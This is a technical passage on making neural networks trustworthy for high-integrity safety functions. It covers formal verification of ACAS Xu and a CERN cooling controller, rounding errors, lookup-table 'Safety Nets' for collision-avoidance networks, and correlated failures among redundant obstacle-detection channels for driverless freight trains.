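Researchers have most often verified networks from ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems intended to replace the one airliners carry today. One version, ACAS Xu, tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. Christensen and colleagues put the full tables at hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

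Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce an early version of the table in about a thousandth of the space, as *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft. Its output is either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

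Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write rules about them. For example, the network must command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced the solver and tested it on these networks, which were about ten times larger than those earlier tools could handle. The developers checked ten properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished.

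The 2026 competition included the same ten properties in 186 checks, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three tools solved every check within the limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the network violated the property in about a quarter of the checks.

A network that satisfied all ten rules could still cause a collision. The rules cover one decision at a time, but ACAS Xu gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the next inputs. Bak and Tran examined the whole sequence under the favourable assumptions that sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice at once and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They started from every way two aircraft at the same altitude could come within 500 feet of each other and worked backwards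 second by second, rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid.

Within a minute, Bak and Tran found encounters that also ended in a near-collision with the original networks and no rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Random simulation would have been a poor way to find such cases. When the aircraft were converging in altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions. However, Bak and Tran proved the system safe with rounded inputs and an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision.

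A proof of this kind needs a model of the plant, meaning whatever the network controls. Fink and colleagues describe how to extend the proof to unlimited time with a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the plant. The plant can never become unsafe if this number is at most 0 in every starting state, is above 0 in every unsafe state, and cannot go from at most 0 to above 0 in a single step. Each condition concerns one step at most, so an ordinary verification tool can check it. The 2026 competition had 12 checks of such functions, on models with two to six variables. The best tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

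The proof applies only as far as the model matches reality. For the train, the model would have to include braking distance, and a proof that assumes dry rails would not cover wet ones.

### What the tools can handle now

The main part of the 2026 competition consisted of 3,373 checks on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This rate overstates its success on hard problems, because 1,080 of the checks were on two tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 adjustable numbers each. It solved all of those and 91 per cent of the rest. Interest in the field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools.

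The winner's results on five groups of networks show where the difficulties lie:

| Networks | Adjustable numbers in each | Time limit per check | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
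| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Whether a tool succeeds depends on more than the network's size. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 checks allowed only a single pixel to change. Vision transformers, a common design for current image models, are harder to verify because they multiply and divide values that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds hard to find. The proposers had already shrunk these networks to two or three layers. For the traffic-sign networks, which classified up to 96 per cent of German signs correctly, the winner found 36 small changes that altered the answer and produced no proofs.

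Verification tools also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 58 from nnenum. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks, while the winner solved only 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample, although ten of its answers elsewhere were wrong or unsupported.

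An assessor at SIL 4 therefore needs more than a tool's output of "proved". A tool can write out its proof in steps that a much simpler program checks, and the organisers hope to make this compulsory eventually. How the developers built the tool would then matter less. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 checks without a recorded error. Its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant, a process very different from the one IEC 61508 prescribes.

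### A cooling controller at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has tried formal verification on an industrial controller. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) studied a network for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. The controller has to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. It sets the fan speed and chooses between three modes. In ventilation mode, the fan drives air through water as it sprays down. In showering mode the fan is off, and in bypass mode the water skips the tower.

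Conventional software could find the best settings by repeatedly predicting how the towers would respond, but a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, usually lacks the memory and computing power to run it. The engineers therefore trained a network to imitate that software. They tested a preliminary version with three temperatures as inputs and four hidden layers of eight units each.

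They checked six properties with three tools. PLCverif, CERN's own program, analyses the code that runs on the PLC. Z3 is a general constraint solver, and nnenum is a specialised network verifier. Times are in seconds, averaged where a property covered several cases:

| Property | Result | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some input leads to each mode | Such inputs found | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 |
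| Some input leads to each range of fan speeds | Such inputs found | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60 to 100 per cent | Violated | 2,469 | 1,049 | – |
| Ventilation mode continues if all temperatures rise | Violated | 144 | 727 | under 1 |
| The mode calculation never overflows | Proved | 11 | – | – |
| A slight change in the inputs does not change the mode | Violated | 3,517 | 2,820 | – |

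For the first two properties, the desired outcome was to find an input, which showed that the network could use all its modes and speeds. A mode that no input could reach would probably be a design error. The violation of the last property was also to be expected, because any controller with several modes must switch somewhere, and the counterexamples showed the engineers where. The fan-speed violation was a real fault. When the engineers entered the three temperatures in a PLC simulator, the network again chose a forbidden speed. The only safety-related property that held was the absence of overflow, from which one can infer little about cooling. CERN had not deployed the network when it presented the work in its *BE ICS activities*.

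The comparison also showed a trade-off between speed and fidelity to the original code. The specialised verifier returned results in under a second, but the engineers had to translate the network by hand, remove its last step and split it in two, which ruled out properties involving both the mode and the fan speed. PLCverif could check all six properties on the code itself but took up to several hours.

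The simplest method, testing every combination of inputs, also worked well for this network. With temperatures rounded to a tenth of a degree, the permitted ranges contain only 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested them all in 288 seconds. If the PLC rounds its inputs in the same way, such a test is as good as a proof. But it soon becomes impractical with more inputs. At the same speed, the test would take eight hours with a fourth input that had 100 possible values, 33 days with a fifth such input and nine years with a sixth.

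### Properties that nobody can write down

Each cooling rule fits on one line because its inputs are temperatures. A rule for the train would have to define a person in terms of pixels, and engineers have no such definition. If they did, they could use it as the detector. Bensalem and colleagues point out that engineers turn to machine learning partly because they cannot program the function by hand.

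Even when a formula exists, it may not express what the engineers meant. Fink and colleagues say that a requirement passes from the safety engineer through the control engineer to a specialist who turns it into logic, and that misunderstandings along the way are common. The CERN study may contain examples, though they could be misprints. Its printed code gives ventilation the number 0 in one property and 2 in another, and the fan-speed rule lacks the "not" that the other five rules have. If the tool had received the fan-speed rule in that form, it would have counted an input with an acceptable fan speed as a violation, so it was important that the engineers checked the result in a simulator.

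For image networks, researchers usually prove local robustness instead, meaning that no small change to a given image alters the answer. This requires only a labelled image, not a definition of a person. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. The most accurate network classified 85 per cent of small photographs correctly. Another classified 84 per cent correctly, and for 66 per cent of the photographs a tool could also prove that changing each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels would not alter the correct answer. For changes of up to 8 levels, the highest proportion with such a proof fell to 35 per cent.

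A higher share would still not give a failure rate for the train, because small regions around known images cover almost none of the images the train could encounter. One set of checks in the competition covered movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre by an indoor robot's camera. The winner proved 93 of 100, but a train moving at 100 kilometres an hour travels that distance in less than a millionth of a second.

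Another approach uses a second network to describe the images. One group of competition problems uses a generator trained to draw road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance. The generator has five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, so "an obstacle at 50 metres" can be written as a formula. The verification tool checks whether the network that estimates the distance comes close to the chosen value for every scene in a range of inputs. The winning tool solved 20 of the 21 problems, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, the proofs cover only images the generator can draw. As with a simulator, engineers would need separate evidence that these include everything the train will meet.

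### From exact numbers to a real computer

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results. In single precision, each operation can change a result by up to about one part in 17 million. A unit that adds 50 products could be off by roughly three millionths of their combined size. This error does not matter in the reactor example, because y is never below 0.5. If the proof had shown only that y stays above one billionth, rounding could push the computed value to 0 or below, and the plant would keep running even though the proof was mathematically correct.

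The problem arose in the competition. Ladner and colleagues explain that the same input can satisfy a rule on one computer and break it on another, depending on the order in which each computer adds the numbers. Until 2026, the organisers accepted an input as a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the rule, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Now a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the rule with no tolerance on a fixed reference installation.

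A verification tool can also make rounding errors. *Reluplex* lists floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that ordinary computers use, among the choices that made its solver fast. For a safety case, engineers can require a proof with a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error, and fix the order of arithmetic operations on the train's computer so that the error has a known limit. They can also choose methods that run the network itself, as the exhaustive test at CERN did, if the test uses the same arithmetic as the train's computer.

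### What a complete proof would change

Suppose engineers had such a proof for the reactor network, covering every temperature and rate of rise in the danger zone and allowing for rounding. No flaw in the training data could then make the network miss a runaway in that zone, because the proof applies to the final weights, however training produced them. This would remove a class of systematic failures. Most conventional safety software has no comparable proof.

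Hardware faults would remain, because the proof applies only to the original weights, but engineers could now allot the whole SIL 4 allowance of 10⁻⁴ per demand to these faults. The specification could also still be wrong, for example if engineers overlooked a side reaction that causes a runaway at temperatures they considered harmless.

How much testing is still necessary depends on how far an assessor trusts the proof and the specification. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that both are right, so that the network's logic never fails. By the conservative Bayesian formula from the discussion of testing, about 7,500 demands without a failure would raise the confidence in SIL 4 to 95 per cent. An assessor who starts at 95 per cent needs no further testing. For a function in continuous use, an assessor who starts at 90 per cent would still need thousands of years of testing, so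 nearly all the confidence would have to come from the proof.

Some tasks have a complete specification, such as the ACAS X table or CERN's original control software, that is too large or too slow to run on the equipment. For these tasks, engineers can compute the right answer for any input in advance, compare the network's answer with it, and store the correct answer in a small table where the two differ. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect network is possible for any real-world task, because failures are too easy to find. They are probably right about cameras on an open railway line, a task that has no complete specification.

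## Storing the network's errors in a table

When engineers know the right answer for every input, they can correct a network's errors with a small table. Researchers have developed this design, called a Safety Net, mainly for aircraft collision avoidance.

Engineers build a Safety Net in four steps:

1. Compute the right answer at every point of a finite grid of inputs.
2. Train a network to reproduce this table, using every entry.
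3. Freeze the network, run it on every entry and compare its answers with the table.
4. Store each entry that the network gets wrong, together with the right answer.

In use, the computer rounds the measured values to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the table. If the point is there, the computer returns the stored answer. Otherwise it runs the network.

Since the grid contains every input the network will ever receive, the network may memorise as much of the table as it can.

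### An example with 36 entries

Suppose that the reactor's temperature and its rate of rise each have six levels, from 0 to 5, and that a slow simulation has worked out whether the plant must shut down (S) or may keep running (R) at each combination:

| Rate of rise | Temp. 0 | Temp. 1 | Temp. 2 | Temp. 3 | Temp. 4 | Temp. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | R | R | R | S† | S |
| 1 | R | R | R | S† | S | S |
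| 2 | R | R | R | S | S | S |
| 3 | R | R | R† | S | S | S |
| 4 | R | S | S | S | S | S |
| 5 | S | S | S | S | S | S |

A very small trained network adds the two levels and shuts the plant down if the sum is above 4.5. It gets 33 of the 36 entries right. The daggers mark its three errors, which are two missed shutdowns and one false alarm. With these three entries stored, the system gives the right answer for all 36.

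The design saves no memory in this case. The full table needs only 36 bits, one per answer, because each bit's position shows which input it belongs to. Each stored error has to include its position, which takes six bits, and the network's three numbers take 96 bits in single precision. A Safety Net is smaller than the table only if a few thousand weights can reproduce millions of entries with few errors.

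### Two collision-avoidance tables

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built Safety Nets for two open-source systems, HCAS and VCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had published both in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* as simplified examples inspired by early versions of ACAS X.

HCAS gives the same five kinds of advice about turning as ACAS Xu. It has 40 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and one of eight times to closest approach. Each network takes the distance, bearing and heading of the other aircraft and covers 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 entries. VCAS gives nine kinds of advice about climbing and descending. It has nine networks, each of which takes four inputs and covers 4,053,465 entries.

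Christensen and colleagues tried networks with two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 units per layer and three activation functions (the operation each unit applies to its sum). They also compared two training targets: the table's score for every possible piece of advice, and the best advice alone. They trained each combination five times. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, and ReLU left fewer errors than the two newer functions. In small networks, training on the best advice alone typically cut the share of entries to be stored to a tenth or less.

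The final HCAS networks have three layers of 100 units and reproduce 99.65 per cent of the entries on average. The VCAS networks have five layers of the same size and reproduce 97.77 per cent. That leaves about 7,500 HCAS entries and 800,000 VCAS entries to store. In a typical training run, VCAS networks made far fewer errors than HCAS networks, so a few poorly fitted VCAS networks probably account for most of their errors.

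The complete HCAS system takes up 4.76 MiB (a mebibyte, MiB, is about 1.05 million bytes) and the VCAS system 222.83 MiB. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with a table-based ACAS X, which needs 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) or more. Compared with 4 GiB, HCAS is about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. Both systems respond in under a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation, well within the one second available.

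The stored entries are essential because a network's errors tend to occur where accuracy matters most. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, concluded that their networks could replace the original table because they did as well in simulation. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five networks of this family with the ACAS Xu tables entry by entry. The networks matched 92 to 99 per cent of the entries that call for no action, but only 57 to 70 per cent of those that call for a turn. Part of the gap may come from differences between versions of the table, since the networks were trained on an early one. With a Safety Net, a less accurate network needs more memory but still gives correct answers at grid points.

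### Between the grid points

A real temperature or distance rarely falls exactly on a grid point. Suppose the reactor is at temperature 3.2 with a rate of rise of 1.1. These values add up to 4.3, so the network alone would let the plant run. An exact search of the stored entries would find nothing, so the computer first rounds the values to (3, 1). It then finds the stored answer and shuts the plant down.

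Christensen and colleagues round in this way, so their networks receive only inputs that somebody has checked. With the original tables, according to their paper, the computer instead interpolates between the scores at the surrounding grid points, so rounding can change the advice. At temperature 2.4 and rate 3.4, the reactor's state rounds to (2, 3), where the plant may keep running, although the advice at the other three surrounding points is to shut down. In HCAS, the bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's assumed position by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 3,100 feet sideways at 40,000 feet away.

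Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, recommend rounding a network's inputs because it makes exhaustive checking possible. They ran a network on all 860,672 points of a collision-avoidance grid in 0.87 seconds and could then check any rule about its advice. A conventional verification tool took 171 seconds to check a single rule on the same network. If engineers run the exhaustive check on the type of computer that will be in service, the result also accounts for that computer's rounding errors. The type of computer matters for a Safety Net too, because if the workstation and the aircraft's computer add numbers in a different order, an entry with two nearly equal scores could be right on one and wrong on the other.

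In the earlier study, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) did not rely on rounding. They fixed the speeds of both aircraft and divided the remaining space of distances, bearings and headings into 304,000 boxes with corners at the table's grid points. They then used verification tools to check each box as a whole. A box passed if the network could give only advice that the table also gives for that box. The system stores the boxes that failed and uses the original table for them.

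| | HCAS, by point | VCAS, by point | Boxes, equal layers | Boxes, narrowing layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the networks with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB | 122 MB | 218 MB |
| Size of the stored part | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 162 kB | 39 kB |

The sizes that Christensen and colleagues give for the box study are puzzling. The 122 MB version has layers of 50 units, yet Jia and Rinard give a total of 2.4 MB for 45 networks of similar width.

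The box method covers every input in its reduced space, including those between grid points, but it is less strict where the advice changes. If the advice is a left turn at one corner of a box and a right turn at another, the method accepts either from the network anywhere in the box. Checking by point allows only one answer at each grid point but relies on rounding for inputs between them.

Engineers can also deal with rounding when they compute the table, by choosing each entry to be right for every state that rounds to it. For the reactor, an entry would be S if any temperature and rate in its cell required a shutdown. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, start from controllers of this general kind. A program divides a machine's possible states into cells and finds, for each cell, the commands that are certain to bring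 the machine to its target without hitting an obstacle, whatever the disturbances within a stated limit. They then train a network on the result and store the exceptions. Where a cell has several acceptable commands, the network has to find only one. On their test problems, this method reduced the controller's memory by a factor of about 7,000 on average.

### What "100 per cent correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues describe their systems as giving 100 per cent correct outputs over the whole grid, meaning that the advice always agrees with the table. This is valuable for a SIL 4 claim because the network then adds no errors of its own and needs no failure rate. One complete run through the table would test the network more thoroughly than thirty thousand test demands.

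The table may also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu tables against the ten rules that researchers had written for the early networks. Four of the rules failed in at least one of the five tables. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the rules are at fault, but a Safety Net would reproduce all of these violations.

The grid can also leave out many real flight conditions. HCAS uses a single speed for both aircraft, 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to about 1,000. The system would round an intruder's speed of 600 feet per second to 200, and its output would still match the table every time. A SIL 4 design would have to treat inputs outside the grid as faults and go to a safe state.

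Sensors and processors can fail as they do in any other system. A Safety Net has one additional weak point. If a memory fault erases a stored entry, the system will again give an answer already known to be wrong. Engineers can guard against this with error-correcting memory and regular checks of the stored data. The software that rounds the inputs and searches the entries must also be developed to SIL 4, but it is short and conventional.

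### Functions that could use it

The design suits control and protection functions that have a few numerical inputs and whose right answers can be calculated in advance by a slow method. The cooling controller at CERN is one candidate. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* discusses another, a warning that an aircraft will overrun the runway. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. If the right answer depends on the past, engineers can add the relevant history as an input, as HCAS does with the previous advice.

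The network must have few inputs, as in CERN's exhaustive test, and computing the right answers can take longer than checking the network. With 20 values for each input, the table for the runway warning would have 64 million entries. At one second per simulation, a thousand processors would need about 18 hours to compute them, or about 32 years with 100 values per input.

Camera images have far too many possible versions for this method. A greyscale image of only 100 × 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸². Nobody could compute a table covering that many images, even with a formula for the right answers. The train could use a Safety Net to decide when to brake, given an obstacle's distance, the train's speed and the gradient, but not to find the obstacle in a camera image.

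### Whether the network is needed

If engineers need the complete table to build a Safety Net, they could also try to compress it without a network. The comparison with 4 GiB makes the network look more useful than it is, because the 4 GiB table belongs to a different, larger system and holds a score for each possible piece of advice. HCAS and VCAS in this form keep only the best advice.

HCAS has 2.15 million entries. At one byte each, a plain list of the advice would take 2.05 MiB, less than the networks alone. VCAS has 36.5 million entries, so its list would take 34.8 MiB, less than a sixth of the Safety Net's size. Packing each entry into four bits would halve that to 17.4 MiB. Christensen and colleagues point out that their format uses about 280 bytes for each stored VCAS entry, and estimate that a simple change would reduce the system to about 20 MiB. The tightest packing, 26 bits per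 stored entry, would reduce it to about 4 MiB. A network could therefore use about a quarter of the packed list's memory for VCAS, but it would not save memory for HCAS.

Boniol and colleagues compressed the much larger ACAS Xu tables, with nearly 90 million entries each, without using a network. They used binary decision diagrams, which find an answer by asking yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the input and store identical branches only once. The diagrams are compact because neighbouring entries often have the same answer. Each takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for the original table with its scores, and gives the same advice for every entry. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds per answer on average, while the networks took 72 to 514.

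The diagrams, like HCAS and VCAS in this form, lack the scores, so the computer cannot interpolate or combine the scores for several nearby aircraft, as ACAS Xu does. A network can approximate the scores in little memory, but a Safety Net that corrects only the advice does not make those scores exact. Majumdar and colleagues make a better case for networks in controllers with many states, where they consider decision diagrams too slow. For a SIL 4 function whose table fits in memory as a list or a diagram, engineers would do better to leave out the network, because they would then have one fewer component to justify.

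## Combining several networks

Nobody can make a table of the right answers for camera images, so the designers of an obstacle detector need another way to deal with a network's errors. One option is to run several detectors side by side. If one misses a person in grey clothes at dusk, another may still stop the train.

### Voting to the safe side

A system with several parallel channels needs a rule for combining their answers into one decision. The example reactor trip uses a majority vote among its three transmitters. In a vote to the safe side, the system acts on a single report of danger and also treats disagreement as danger. Railways were using this rule in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention that Swedish State Railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two separately written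 programs, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

Suppose that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clear stretches of track, and that the channels err independently:

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can stop the train | 0.16% | 2% |
| Three channels, any can stop the train | 0.0064% | 3% |
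| Three channels, two must agree to stop it | 0.47% | 0.03% |

Voting to the safe side reduces missed obstacles but increases false alarms. A majority vote reduces both, but with three channels it misses about 70 times as many obstacles as voting to the safe side.

### A design for driverless freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) apply this idea to freight trains that run at up to 120 kilometres an hour with nobody on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They accept a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. In a follow-up report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues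 (2023) note that this reasoning may not hold for dangerous goods, and they would keep a driver on those trains.

The design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel detects obstacles with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing. The two channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring, and they do not communicate. If either reports an obstacle, so does the module. (Gleirscher and colleagues call this "two out of two" because both channels must report a clear track, but other engineers call it "one out of two" because one channel is enough to stop the train.) The three modules use differently trained networks and different image-processing software, and the train brakes as soon as the modules' results differ. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

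From published results, Gleirscher and colleagues concluded that neither kind of channel currently has an error probability below 2 per cent. Their example assumes 4 per cent. If the two channels in a module err independently, the module misses

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

of all obstacles. They also assume that an obstacle, or a stretch of degraded images, occurs twice a day. One module then fails dangerously at a rate of

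(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

and three independent modules at

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single module, which does not match its inputs. Peleska and colleagues give the correct figure, and the error does not affect the result for three modules. The calculation includes only one chance to detect each obstacle, which is reasonable if a channel that misses an obstacle once would keep missing it.

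Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the sensors, the wiring and the voter, which combines the answers. These faults made almost no difference to the result because they are much rarer than misses. The result therefore depends on multiplying the six miss probabilities.

At 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the design is nearly 300 times better than its SIL 3 target and about 30 times better than SIL 4 requires. It would also need little testing. A few hundred test obstacles can show that a channel misses no more than 4 per cent of obstacles, whereas testing the SIL 4 limit directly would take 25 million if one obstacle appears every 12 hours. But there is good reason to check the multiplication, because the result is lower than 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lowest target that IEC 61508 allows for a single system.

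### Looking for kinds of obstacle that a network misses

Engineers need a miss probability for each channel before they can multiply the probabilities together. To find these with fewer images than plain counting would take, Gleirscher and colleagues adapt the coupon collector's problem from probability theory, which is to work out how many packets a collector has to buy to get every picture in a series. For example, it takes 14.7 throws of a die on average to see all six faces.

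In their version, the pictures are classes of images that the network treats alike. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing on the way. The test has four steps:

1. Work out the classes of images that the trained network recognises as obstacles.
2. Draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has turned up, and repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is.
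3. Suppose that there is one more class, with probability p, which the network mistakes for clear track. Calculate how many draws would almost certainly include it.
4. Make that many draws. If no such image turns up, conclude that the class does not exist.

If too many images fit no known class, the developers retrain the network and start again.

Knowing the classes shows whether the test has exercised every way the network recognises an obstacle, but it does not make rare misses easier to find. As in any failure-free test, a class that makes up one obstacle in 30,000 can easily be missing from 30,000 draws. The conclusion in Step 4 should therefore be that any undiscovered class is rarer than p, not that none exists. The test also cannot find a kind of obstacle that is absent from the database. Peleska and colleagues tried their method for finding classes on handwritten digits because no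 public collection of railway obstacle images existed.

These limits are not serious for a channel that may miss 4 per cent of obstacles, but they become serious if several channels share the same undiscovered class.

### Whether the channels fail independently

Gleirscher and colleagues test whether the channels are independent. For each test image, a program identifies the pixels that each channel's answer depended on. A chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two quantities are related, then compares the two sets of pixels across all images. If they are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels also miss obstacles independently.

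That conclusion does not follow. Suppose one channel recognises people by the outline of their legs and the other by the colour of their faces. The two channels use different pixels, but outlines and colours both fade at dusk. Gleirscher and colleagues consider fog, snow and sandstorms, and expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become uniform or noisy and to raise an alarm. But an image taken at dusk can look normal and still be too dark for either channel to find the person.

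Counting the obstacles that both channels miss is a more direct test, but even this can overlook a dangerous dependence. Suppose that one obstacle in 1,000 is hard to detect, so that each channel has an even chance of missing it, and that the channels do slightly better on the rest, which keeps their average miss rate at 4 per cent. On any particular obstacle, the channels still err independently. But all six miss a hard obstacle once in 2⁶ = 64 times, so the dangerous failure rate is at least

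(2/24) × (1/1,000) × (1/64) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

This is nearly 4,000 times the rate for three independent modules, and 13 times the SIL 3 target. Yet in a test with 10,000 obstacles, a single module would miss about 18 instead of the expected 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The rate is the same if 1 per cent of each module's misses are common to all three modules, whatever the cause. The system's failure rate depends almost entirely on this share:

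| Share of a module's misses common to all three | Dangerous failures per hour | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 4 |
| 0.001% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | None |

The system can meet the SIL 4 limit only if all three modules share at most about one in 14,000 of a module's misses. Since a module misses only 16 obstacles in 10,000, engineers would need about 25 million test obstacles to show this, as many as they would need to test the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for very reliable software.

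Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, expect separately developed channels to fail together more often than independence predicts, because some demands are harder than others for every developer. They know of no simple way to put an upper limit on the correlation, so assessors have to evaluate the system as a whole. Records of the individual channels can help a little. In one of their examples, two channels are known to fail on 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 demands, which would give the pair a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁷ if the failures were independent. Under one set of prior beliefs, an assessor who knows only these rates and that the pair has handled 10,000 demands without failing together can be 95 per cent sure that its PFD is below 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. If the records also show that the channels failed ten and five times, always separately, the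 limit drops to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

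Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Three or more failed together in 704 tests, where fewer than one would be expected, and eight failed together in two tests. This matters for the freight train because its calculated failure rate depends on six channels hardly ever failing together.

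Many of the shared errors came from similar misunderstandings. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, and programs from both universities shared them.

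The result covers one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system built from separately written versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that such versions are useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

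### Whether separately trained networks share errors

Networks do not misunderstand geometry in the way students do, but they can learn from similar data and find the same images difficult. The measurements closest to the train's task come from Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They ran up to five different object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors:

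| Number of detectors | Objects on which all of them erred |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.4% |

If each detector erred independently on 19.4 per cent of objects, all five would be wrong on about 0.03 per cent. The measured share is more than 100 times as high. The fifth detector corrected only about an eighth of the errors the other four shared.

How often two detectors are wrong on the same objects depends partly on their designs. Two detectors from the YOLO family, versions 8 and 11, were both wrong on 14.5 per cent of objects. FCOS and SSD, which use different designs, shared the fewest errors of any pair and were both wrong on 7.1 per cent. That is still nearly twice the maximum of 3.9 per cent that Nagao and Machida's figures imply for this pair if their errors were independent.

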